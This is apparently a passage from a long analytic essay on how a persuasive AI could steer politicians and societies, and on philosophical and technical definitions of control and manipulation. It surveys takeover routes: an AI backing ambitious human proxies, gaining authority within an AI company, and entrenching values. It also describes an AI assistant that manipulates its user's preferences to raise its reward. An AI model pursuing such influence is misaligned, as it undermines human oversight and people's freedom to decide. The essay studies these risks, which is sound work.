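This kind of influence requires little eloquence. The politician believes the AI because doing so has served her well, and if she checked everything it told her, she would fall behind rivals who didn't. According to the post, such an AI could probably convince most people of something slightly crazy, though not that 1 + 1 = 3. Governments are already giving AI the access it would need for this. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

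One reader answered that democracies survive even though human advisers are often unreliable too. The reader said that experts exaggerate the threats their own field studies, that some have political biases, and that politicians trust them too much or too little. The post's author replied that a human adviser seldom influences many decision-makers at once, and that politicians with human advisers still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could summarise the documents, meetings and objections for all of them. The reader conceded that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for the problem.

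The effect of biased advice on a society depends heavily on how many officials share an adviser. If a hundred officials each have a different biased adviser, they will make different mistakes, and many of these will cancel out. If all hundred rely on the same AI, they will make the same mistake at the same time, like the council members who copied their leader. Democracies have centuries of experience with advisers who disagree with one another, but none with a single adviser whom everyone listens to.

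### Ambitious people as proxies

According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an AI could take power through people who already want it. It would find a number of ambitious people, help each of them to rise in politics, and concentrate its help on whoever made progress. The essay's evidence that this is possible is that Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler took over countries with merely human abilities. Critics may say that these men were lucky, and the essay answers that an AI can back many candidates. Suppose that it backs 100 people, each with a 1% chance of success. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

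$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Their chances of success wouldn't be independent, however. Candidates in the same country would compete for the same office, and exposing one would put everyone on guard against the rest. This is close to the view of the friend whom the essay is answering, who thought there is something like an efficient market for power, in which rivals quickly contest any easy gain. People notice when a trick has worked on their neighbours and start to resist it, whereas a flaw in a computer program lets an attacker into every copy until somebody repairs it.

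The essay replies that societies have often failed to resist political geniuses in times of crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity for him. An AI could also wait for a crisis, which might be mass unemployment caused by AI.

Dictators have seized countries, but that doesn't prove that anyone could have picked the right person beforehand. According to the essay, Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, but many people who are now forgotten presumably wrote about such plans too. A proxy who wins may also stop listening to the AI, since new rulers have often got rid of the people who helped them to power. To prevent that, the AI would need some hold over him, such as running the surveillance he depends on.

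The heads of AI companies might be easier targets. Their models write software that runs almost everywhere and, by the essay's estimate, can reach almost a billion people. An AI would only have to convince one of these executives that it deserved more authority within the company, without helping him seize anything, and he might well want to believe that about something he had built. People who would resist a would-be dictator might not resist this, because from outside it would look like an ordinary business decision.

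### Values that nobody wants to change back

An AI could also change a society by changing what its people value, without putting anyone new in power. Barnes observes that ideologies already compete, and that the ones that recruit aggressively and keep their members tend to grow. Today they are bad at keeping members, because children often reject what their parents believe or pick up only part of it. Suppose 80% of believers' children keep the creed in each generation and nobody converts to it. After five generations, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the founders' descendants still hold it. If AI tutors and companions raise the rate to 99%, about 95% still hold it after five generations.

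Parents who fear being manipulated by other people's AI would have a reason to buy such tutors, and each purchase would make other families more anxious. In Barnes's extreme scenarios, the world ends up with stable authoritarian states or ideological groups so isolated that they can no longer reason or cooperate with one another.

*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) raises the related concern that AI could entrench preferences that people would not have reached by thinking more carefully. Such a change is hard to undo because people judge it by the values they have after it. Suppose the residents of the river town gradually come to feel that making a public decision without an AI's advice is irresponsible. A candidate who proposes that the council should think for itself will then seem reckless to them, even if they are right about all the facts.

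Several researchers doubt that anyone could steer a culture like this. Huxiu reports that Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist who studies AI persuasion, thinks persuasion is already closer to its maximum effectiveness than its minimum, because people have studied it for thousands of years. Brendan Nyhan, another researcher quoted there, notes that every new communication technology has caused similar fears and that many of them proved exaggerated. The skill of changing a culture may also be more limited than skill in mathematics, because it is harder to improve. A mathematician can check whether a proof works, while someone trying to change a culture gets slow, noisy feedback from people who are changing for many other reasons.

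Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, answers that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really is in her interest and show her why, and that most persuasion doesn't depend on psychological tricks. An AI much better than people at finding deals that benefit both sides would be much more persuasive than people, even if every human weakness for flattery or fear had already been fully exploited. This answers the objection about ceilings fairly well, but it limits anyone who wants to steer a society, because an AI restricted to honest deals can lead people only through steps they are glad to take. It might still lead them a long way, since each deal changes which ones look attractive next.

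Noise protects a culture for a while too. Suppose that public opinion on some value moves at random by about σ points a year, and that an AI pushes it by μ points a year in a constant direction. After *T* years the push adds up to μ*T*, while the random movements, which partly cancel, typically add up to σ√*T*. The two are equal when

$$T = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

If public opinion moves randomly by about 2 points a year and an AI pushes it 0.2 points a year in one direction, the push takes 100 years to move opinion as far as the random movements typically do. For the first few decades, nobody could detect the push from the polls. The calculation assumes that people never push back and that whoever controls the AI wants the same thing for a century, both of which seem doubtful for a human government. An AI with fixed goals might easily meet the second condition.

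### When several AIs persuade the same people

Rival persuaders could undo an AI's work, as a second adviser might in the river town. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued either for or against the theory. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People it had argued into a conspiracy theory even trusted AI more than people it had argued out of one. But a later correction reversed the damage.

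In the experiment, the researchers made sure that people received the correction. Outside the experiment, two equally skilled persuaders cancel out only if they reach the same people. Suppose that each can move a listener by 10 points, and that 60% of the public hears both, 30% hears only the first and 10% hears only the second. The average opinion moves by (0.30 − 0.10) × 10 = 2 points towards the first. Equally skilled persuaders therefore compete for attention, and that competition favours whoever has more money or owns the most popular product.

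A second AI helps the politician only if its goals lead it to expose the first and it can do so. The two might cooperate even if their goals differ. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes several ways she might react if they argue in front of her, besides finding out the truth. She might set up a procedure for settling such disputes, dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary error, or start to trust one AI far more than the other. She might also lose confidence in both, but then she would be slower than her rivals.

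Losing confidence in every argument can be perfectly rational. Suppose that she thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that an AI can find a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If she hears a convincing case, the probability that the claim is true rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75.$$

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If AI can make an equally convincing case for 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, then after hearing such a case she should still put the probability that the claim is true at 0.5, so she has learned nothing by listening. Ordinary people in this position have little reason to listen to anybody outside their own group. Two longtime writers on AI risk, Daniel Kokotajlo (in a 2020 essay on AI persuasion tools) and Wei Dai, worried that AI persuasion could damage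 people's ability to reason together in this way. The people in such a society wouldn't steer it very well, even though no single persuader would be steering it.

Forbidding an AI to lie is a partial remedy, because it makes false claims harder to argue for. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time. This remedy works only where the people who run an AI choose to restrain it, and it doesn't stop the AI from selecting which true things to mention.

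Competition disappears if everyone uses the same system, and people may not notice. In the story of the politician, six sources confirm what the AI told her about her adviser, and all of them trace back to the same AI. The same thing could happen if a newspaper, a law firm and a rival party's research office buy different products built on one model. If that model favours one side of a question, all three will lean the same way, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. The post suggests limiting how far copies of an AI can coordinate, for example by not giving them a huge shared memory across a government. That would make it harder for the copies to plan together, but copies with the same bias would still give the same advice.

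### What steering would look like

It should be easier to detect an attempt to steer a society than to tell whether it worked. A chatbot's arguments appear in its answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. In May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, the problem was obvious without an audit. A subtler bias in how a chatbot summarises the news would take many comparisons to find.

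Another useful measure is how often people give an AI an opening to persuade them. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. If that second figure rose to 5%, we could no longer infer much about elections from the eight-week experiment. Linch instead watches how much professional persuaders use AI. People in industries that depend on persuasion use it about as much as other office workers do, while software engineers use it far more. If salespeople, lobbyists and fundraisers suddenly rushed to hand their work over to AI, that would suggest it had started to persuade people who hadn't volunteered to listen.

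Steering would be easiest to see when a company changes its model. Suppose a new version gives more favorable answers about nuclear power than the old one did, and its users then come to favor nuclear power more, while similar people who use another company's AI don't. The model is probably the cause. One such shift might be a coincidence, but if users' opinions kept following each new version, including versions that reversed direction, whoever chose the model's views would also be setting public opinion.

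Governments could test their own officials in a similar way. They could choose at random which of two AIs summarises the documents for each routine decision, and compare what the officials decide. If towns with one AI close their old bridges and similar towns with the other keep them open, the summaries are causing the difference. But neither test works once everyone relies on the same system, because both need a second AI that people use and that doesn't share the first one's bias.

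## What separates influence from control

If towns that use one AI close their old bridges and similar towns that use another keep theirs open, the AIs clearly influence the towns, but neither necessarily controls them. The first AI may favour closure because of a quirk in its training, and it might be unable to get a town to keep its bridge open even if its makers wanted that.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control in *Elbow Room* (1984) captures this difference. A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone with a radio handset controls a model aeroplane because she can make it climb, dive or turn as she likes. She controls it even though she can't make it swim, because swimming isn't one of its normal states. Likewise, the adviser in the river town controls the official's decision if he can get her to make any of the decisions she might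 normally make, even if no report he could write would get the bridge demolished.

### What control adds to influence

Dennett's definition is all or nothing, but it can be turned into a matter of degree. For each outcome *x* in the normal range, take the message *m* that is most likely to produce it. Then look at the outcome that is hardest to produce:

$$C = \min_x \max_m P(x \mid m).$$

If *C* is 1, the persuader can be certain of getting any of the outcomes. The council member who received one of four messages had a 0.70 probability of approving the bridge after one message and a 0.70 probability of rejecting it after another, so *C* was 0.70. With two possible outcomes, *C* can't exceed 0.5 if the messages make no difference, because approval and rejection can't both be more likely than not.

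An advertisement that raises the share of shoppers who buy a brand of coffee from 2% to 3% increases sales by half. That is a lot of influence, but *C* is only 0.03, because 97 of every 100 shoppers still don't buy the coffee.

A teacher can have a lot of influence over what her class believes and still have little control over it. She can convince almost everyone that 91 isn't a prime number by showing that it is 7 times 13. But if she wanted them to believe that it is prime, they could do the multiplication and find out that she was wrong. The truth doesn't limit an adviser in the same way if he has an accurate report to support each decision he might want. Honesty therefore restricts a persuader's control mostly on questions where the evidence points one way, and on many political questions there is plenty of true material for each side.

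Control also requires the ability to overcome resistance. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causing something is different from controlling it. Someone who fires a cannon causes the ball to land where it does but can't correct for a gust of wind after firing, whereas a drone pilot can. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe this kind of correction as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They add that a controller needs *requisite variety*, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Suppose the official might be in any of six moods on Friday, and each calls for a different report. An adviser with three reports can get his way in at most three of those moods, even if he can read her mood perfectly.

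Finally, control requires a goal. A flood can reliably close a bridge, but it doesn't control the town, because it has no preference about whether the bridge is open. The adviser will write a second report if the first one fails, whereas a flood that recedes before reaching the road won't adapt to close the bridge some other way.

### A teacher, an advertiser and a perfect predictor

We can know how much control a persuader has without knowing whether the person being persuaded has any reason to object. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett addresses this by asking how far one person is subject to another's will. A person is not subject to another's will at all if she would not reject the other's intention and methods on learning of them. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is free in this sense, although the hypnotist doesn't give him reasons. A religious believer who wants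 to protect her faith is not free when someone forces her to listen to arguments for atheism, even good ones. Garnett adds that the person's acceptance must not itself result from being subject to another's will.

When a person would object, how much an influence subjects her to another's will depends on how strongly she would object, how much it raises the probability of the intended action, and how specific the intention is. Getting someone to stay in her room subjects her more than getting her to stay in the country, because it leaves her less to decide.

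The advertiser scores low on all of this. Most shoppers would object only mildly, and the advertisement hardly changes the chance that any one of them buys the coffee. Teachers are harder to place, because they deliberately shape beliefs that will guide their pupils for decades. Garnett compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High gives its pupils fixed beliefs that no evidence can shake. Enlightened College teaches its pupils to question everything, including what it teaches. Its teachers want pupils to believe whatever is true, which is a less specific intention than wanting them to accept a fixed list of doctrines. These teachers also can't reliably predict what their pupils will eventually conclude, so they have much less control over those pupils as adults.

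A perfect predictor can have as much control over the graduates of Enlightened College as Indoctrination High has over its own. Ordinary indoctrinators have to make people's beliefs rigid because they can't foresee how flexible beliefs will change. A predictor can leave people open-minded and choose what they come across, knowing how they will revise their views. Critical thinking alone would therefore not protect people from a superintelligence that predicts this well, though it will still protect them from less capable persuaders and from a predictor that is often wrong.

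### When someone has predicted the choice

*Compatibilists* believe that free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything people do. They consider an action free if it comes from a person's own reasons in the right way, even if someone predicted it correctly. Suppose a woman turns down a bribe, as her friends predicted she would because they knew she was honest. It would be odd to conclude that people become less free the better their friends know them.

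*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes this more precise by asking which facts make a difference to an action. When someone raises her arm because she intends to, her intention makes a difference. Without it she wouldn't have raised her arm, and with it she would do so again in similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons doesn't explain the action in this way, because many slightly different states would also have raised her arm.

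The official's decision to close the bridge passes this test if we look only at her intention, since she wouldn't have closed the bridge without intending to. The result is different for the concern for safety that led to the intention. Suppose that the adviser has so many accurate reports that he can get either decision from an official with any of the usual concerns:

| What the official cares about most | She reads every report | The adviser chooses and wants the bridge closed | The adviser chooses and wants it open |
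|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Ambulance times | Open | Closed | Open |
| Cost | Second survey | Closed | Open |

The fate of the bridge depends on what the official cares about when she reads everything, but only on what the adviser wants when he chooses what she reads. If she had cared most about ambulances, he would have found a report on a faster route for them, and she would have closed the bridge anyway. So the compatibilists are right that prediction alone is harmless, as with the sister who had no reports to hand over, but this doesn't show that the official is just as free when the predictor also chooses what she reads.

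### Nesov's comparison with physics

Nesov's *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* applies the compatibilist reply to the case of a superintelligence that shapes everything around a person. People already live in a physical world that determines what they do, and they still make their own decisions. Nesov compares the situation to an optimising compiler, which translates human-readable code into fast machine code. The machine code may look nothing like the original, but its behaviour still depends on what the original meant, even after the original is deleted. Likewise, a superintelligence that models a person accurately would carry out her decisions without making them.

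*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (Nesov, 2025) argues that people need influence over their actions to have agency, but don't automatically lose agency when something else also influences those actions, foresees them or carries them out. A superintelligence may ignore people, just as an asteroid may hit them, but Nesov denies that its greater power alone would make human decisions obsolete. This is a reasonable correction to people who assume that a difference in intelligence is enough to remove agency.

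The comparison with physics is weaker when the superintelligence has plans for people, because physics doesn't arrange anyone's circumstances to get a particular decision. One commenter objected that if a superintelligence could always choose circumstances that led people to the decisions it wanted, the immediate causes of their actions would still be inside them, but those actions would serve someone else's goals. Gravity has no goals, but in the table above, changing what the adviser wants changes what happens to the bridge.

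The commenter asked what is missing in these cases, since someone who mindlessly repeats whatever a cult leader says has still chosen to obey and can stop. Nesov again answers that enough manipulation leaves no person there to decide. To say which decisions would have been the person's own, he imagines many possible life histories without such interference. This answer makes sense for an AI that rewrites somebody's brain, but it doesn't help much with the official, who read one accurate report and thought about it overnight. She was obviously still there to decide, even though her adviser got the decision he wanted.

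The same commenter didn't think such arrangements were always bad. A superintelligence might help a woman find a spouse by hacking a self-driving taxi so that it bumps into her car when the right person is nearby. The commenter considered this a fancier version of seating two friends next to each other at a dinner party. By Garnett's standard, whether that comparison holds depends on whether she would mind if she found out.

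### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The philosopher Derk Pereboom denies that the presence of a controller with goals makes the crucial difference. He is an *incompatibilist*, someone who believes that free will can't exist if earlier events determine everything people do. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out Pereboom's best-known argument, which describes a Professor Plum who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for free will. For example, he acts in character, responds to reasons and can understand moral ones. There are four versions of the story:

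1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene later.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made Plum reason this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier events determine everything.

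Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks Plum still wouldn't be responsible if the neuroscientists were replaced by a machine that had come into existence by chance, because in every case causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does.

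Compatibilists have replied in two ways. Michael McKenna takes what he calls the hard line and holds that Plum is free and responsible even after the neuroscientists press the button. This position is consistent, but many people find it very difficult to believe. Others take the soft line and look for a relevant difference between the cases.

Buckareff finds one by comparing the button with a thought experiment by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces the nerve signals needed to carry them out. The man's arm moves just as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, so most philosophers of action would say that he hasn't really acted. Buckareff argues that Plum likewise doesn't really decide to kill White in the first case, because the neuroscientists take over the process of making up his mind. The same would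 be true if a device carried out the neuroscientists' intentions, even if the device wasn't an agent, so the argument would also cover an AI that intervened directly in someone's brain on behalf of its makers. But nobody took over the official's reasoning about the bridge. Buckareff explains what is wrong with pressing a button in someone's head, but not whether the official was free.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes another soft-line reply. Fischer thinks that Plum can be responsible if someone designed him from the beginning of his life to act this way, but not if someone manipulates him directly just before he acts. Fischer may be right about responsibility, but his distinction would be a poor guide to control, because an AI that designs a person's whole character can control her far more thoroughly than one that interferes with a single decision.

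Other replies depend on whether anyone is doing the manipulating. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses a standard problem for them: if a natural force such as lightning did to Plum's brain exactly what the button did, many people would excuse him too, although nobody had manipulated him. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias object that the argument assumes perfect prediction, which they say is impossible in a world with laws of nature like ours, even if earlier events determine everything. But a manipulator doesn't need certainty. Garnett points out that making an action very likely counts, in the ordinary sense, as bringing it about.

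Garnett's own solution is to separate responsibility from freedom. He thinks a manipulated person may deserve praise or blame for what she does and still lack an important kind of freedom, because she is subject to somebody else's will. Lightning can't take that freedom from anyone, since it has no will. The distinction works well in the river town, where voters can hold the official responsible for closing the bridge and she can still complain that her adviser made the decision for her.

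### The intervener who never acts

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a manipulator, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this unnecessarily. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, ready to intervene if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided the action, but he did it for his own reasons, and Frankfurt concluded that he is responsible for it.

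Critics ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story seems to assume determinism, which incompatibilists say rules out responsibility anyway. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided differently after Black saw the sign. This is a difficulty for Frankfurt's argument, but less so for the AI version, since an AI that is right 99 times in 100 would be nearly as effective as Black.

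Suppose such an AI watches a thousand decisions in the river town. Officials make 950 of them the way it wants without its interference, and it steers the other 50 with well-chosen reports. By Frankfurt's argument, the officials are fully responsible for the 950, and Garnett wouldn't consider them subject to the AI's will in those cases, because it didn't get them to do anything. An auditor would find interference in only 50 decisions, even though all thousand went the way the AI wanted. If it had wanted a different outcome in any of the 950, it would have interfered there too.

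### A kind master

Philip Pettit thinks that people in this position are already unfree, even if the AI never interferes. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit argues that the slave is unfree because he can live as he likes only as long as his master permits it, though he would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you. The slave has good reason to keep the master in a good mood and to avoid subjects that might annoy him. Pettit calls this dependence *domination*, and the master's kindness doesn't remove it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) reports that Robert Sparrow has extended this argument to AI, including AI that is friendly to people.

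Suppose the neurophysiologist in Peacocke's example always produces exactly the movements that a man intends. The man would get everything he wanted, but the neurophysiologist would still decide whether his arm moved. A superintelligence that always did what people wanted would put them in a similar position if they couldn't stop it from changing its policy.

One objection is that hardly anyone would be free by this standard. A determined neighbour could burn down the official's house, and a large enough group of citizens could overpower anybody. Pettit can answer that laws, courts and elections deter people from using such power, so neighbours and governments can't interfere at will. But a superintelligence that could steer the judges and voters would also control the checks on itself. To end its domination, people would need a check that it couldn't get past by persuasion. Bales mentions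 another possibility, that AI systems could create institutions to limit their own members' power over people. Those institutions would protect people only if AI systems couldn't repeal them whenever they liked.

People could also make themselves harder to steer. Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's remark that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings", but adds that someone who loves her strings will protect them from would-be puppeteers. She can do this by keeping her thinking private. Dennett considers the wish to be completely unpredictable an exaggerated version of the same wish. A poker player who hides her cards doesn't have to play at random. The official could keep her doubts about the bridge from her adviser, but that is harder with an AI assistant that reads her messages and drafts her replies.

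### Power over people and power to act

Even an AI that never steers anyone's decisions could leave people powerless. Bales distinguishes *power over* others, the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, from *power to* act, the ability to do a wide range of things. Power over people doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach tells the players how to train and where to play, but they have agreed to this and the coach does it for their benefit. Bales calls power over others domination only when it is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can use it against people's interests.

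Money, technology and knowledge are mainly forms of power to act, and one party can gain them without another losing them. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and also give other people more years to pursue their own plans. But when one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses power. So even if AI systems seek power because it helps with almost any goal, people won't necessarily lose power as a result. To show that they would, we also need a reason to expect AI to seek power over people, or to gain its power to act at their expense.

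Bales describes two forms of disempowerment besides domination, neither of which requires AI to predict or persuade people. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, for example because AI systems have taken the necessary land or energy. *Disenfranchisement* is losing influence over the direction of civilisation. For example, humanity might keep a comfortable Earth while AI systems shape the rest of the galaxy without consulting anyone.

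An AI would have reason to steer people mainly while they could do useful work for it or threaten its plans. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone, because the AI would need to be strong enough to control people but not so strong that it could ignore them. This zone may not exist, and even within it, the AI might gain more from trade than from domination. Bales regards current arguments for radical disempowerment as speculative. He also expects AI to pose much less of a threat if its goals are limited in time and scale, because it would then have little reason to control civilisation. But if AI shaped people's beliefs and preferences so that they directed civilisation towards the AI's goals, he thinks this would raise similar issues to disenfranchisement, even though people would still hold office and vote.

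Chin and colleagues define control from the human side, as the ability to set goals that are plausible but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. People can lose control in this sense without AI gaining any, for instance if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. If a benevolent superintelligence would keep every bridge safe whatever people did, safe bridges would be as much a foregone conclusion as the sunrise. The uncomfortable implication is that people wouldn't be in control of bridge safety, even though they got exactly what they wanted.

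### Shaping people who don't exist yet

In all these cases, a person already exists whose wishes the AI might respect or override. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis considered a future in which a few people, called the Conditioners, can decide what later generations will value. Lewis accepted that parents and teachers have always shaped children, but he thought they usually passed on values they believed they were bound by too. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

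Lewis feared for the Conditioners as well as for the people they shape. They would decide what counts as good for everyone else, so they couldn't appeal to that standard when making their own choices. Having set traditional morality aside, they would have only their impulses to guide them, and these come from nature. Humanity's greatest victory over nature would therefore leave humanity ruled by whatever impulses a few people happened to have.

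The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in his 2024 essay *On the Abolition of Man*. He takes the danger of tyranny over future people seriously but doesn't accept that it follows from regarding human values as part of nature. People who believe this can still care about other people's freedom and tell teaching from brainwashing. That seems right, but it shows only that the Conditioners could behave decently, and it doesn't protect the people they shape if they don't.

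Garnett's account explains why the Conditioners have so much more power than ordinary parents. Parents can make some values more likely in their children, but they can't choose exact values for their great-grandchildren or rely on getting them. Garnett's test of whether someone would object is harder to apply when an AI chooses a person's values before her birth. If an AI changes an adult's values, we can ask what she would have said beforehand, but a person whose values were chosen before birth has no earlier self to consult, and the AI may also have made her glad of its choice. Under Garnett's rule, acceptance that comes from subjection doesn't count, so her gladness can't settle whether she would object, but the rule gives no other way to settle it. The problem may extend to all the terms used to separate influence from control. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes claims that concepts such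 as agency and manipulation rest on a mistaken picture of how minds work.

Most of these writers weren't thinking of a persuasive superintelligence. Applied to one, their views give roughly these verdicts:

| View | The AI could steer people but never does | It steers them by choosing true information | It changes their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's 1984 definition | It has control if it could get any of their normal choices | It has control if it can get whichever choice it wants | It has control on the same condition |
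| McKenna's hard line | They are free and responsible | They are free and responsible if they respond to reasons | They may still be free and responsible |
| Nesov | Their decisions are their own | Their decisions are their own unless the information warps them | Drastic changes may leave nobody whose decisions they could be |
| Pereboom | They aren't responsible if causes beyond their control determine what they do | The same | The same |
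| Fischer | They can be responsible | They can be responsible if they use their own judgement | They can be responsible if the AI designed them from the start, but not if it intervenes directly later |
| Garnett | They aren't subject to its will | They are subject to its will if they would object on learning of it | They are subject to its will if they would object, and acceptance that the AI gave them doesn't count |
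| Pettit | It dominates them unless they can check its power | It dominates them, even if all the information is true | It dominates them, even if they like the result |
| Bales | It dominates them potentially if its power is illegitimate | It dominates them actively if it uses illegitimate power | This raises similar issues to disenfranchisement if it also steers civilisation |
| Lewis | It hasn't conditioned anyone | This is closer to teaching if the AI accepts the same standards as they do | Later generations are what the AI wanted them to be |

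## Attempts to define manipulation precisely enough for a machine

Any of these verdicts may help a person judge a particular case, but an engineer who wants an AI never to manipulate anyone needs a stricter test. The AI must be able to apply the test to its own messages, and the test must still work when the AI would gain by getting round it. Researchers have tried several approaches, and each fails in a different way.

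An AI whose reward depends on satisfying people has a reason to change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

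Forbidding the AI to change what people want would be too broad a rule, because true information can also change what people want. An official in a river town wants a bridge closed once she learns that its bearings are cracked, and the rule would stop the AI from telling her about them.

The usual definitions don't settle whether the official's adviser manipulated her. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The adviser fits both definitions, because his evidence was honest but the official didn't know that he had picked it for its effect on her.

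### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues found that definitions of manipulation combine four features in different ways. They call these features axes because each is a matter of degree.

An AI has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. Engineers can look for this incentive by diagramming how the AI's actions affect its reward and checking whether any path runs through a person's beliefs or wishes. But an AI that has an incentive to manipulate people may never learn how. An AI may also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, since a language model can pick up manipulative tactics from, for example, characters in novels. Other parties may have the incentive instead. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that advertisers and platform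 operators can shape an AI's behaviour through contracts and default settings.

An AI has *intent* if it plans its behaviour for the effect on people. One way to test for this is to change the consequences of staying silent and see whether the AI starts to talk. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent in general, or on how much of it a definition should require. But a definition that leaves intent out could count an accident as manipulation, such as when an AI trying random actions while learning does something covert and harmful once.

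*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If the person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she agrees to it and coercion when she doesn't. That seems too simple, since people can openly make each other feel guilty, and many would call this manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure, because even designers don't fully understand how their systems work, and asking someone whether an AI changed her behaviour may lead her to answer yes.

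*Harm* is the main reason to worry about manipulation, but manipulation isn't always harmful. Registering people as organ donors unless they object takes advantage of their inertia and probably saves lives. To decide whether an influence harmed someone, we also have to compare her with how she would have been without it and judge which changes are for the worse. If a news service makes its readers more left-wing, they will disagree about whether it harmed them.

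None of the four features is falsehood, since true statements can manipulate people too.

By these criteria, the river town's adviser had an incentive and an intention, and he was covert about why he chose the report. If the bridge was dangerous, he did no harm, so a definition that requires all four features would not count his influence as manipulation. It would also exclude a superintelligence with good aims that made every decision in the town this way. Dropping the harm requirement would cover both cases, but some researchers go further and count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include an AI tutor's choice of the exercises from which a pupil learns most. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) first evaluates whether an influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong.

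Companies have to test their models before anyone agrees on a definition of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. In the paper's terms, every attempt causes *process harm*, while *outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. They instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics and gave others only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

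Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative tactics in the model's messages and measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The number of tactics didn't consistently predict the amount of change, so a company can't estimate how much a model will sway people by counting its tactics. It also can't identify manipulation from the amount of change, because honest arguments change people's beliefs and behaviour too, so the researchers call this measure persuasive efficacy.

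### When the person who keeps the score can change

Most methods of training an AI treat a person's wishes as fixed. The standard model, a *Markov decision process*, consists of a set of situations *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for what each action leads to, and a function *R* that scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ. They define a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process* as

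$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle,$$

where Θ is the set of states of mind that the person might reach. The rule *T* now gives the probability of each new situation together with each new state of mind, and every state of mind has its own scoring function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The same event can therefore get different scores, depending on which version of the person judges it.

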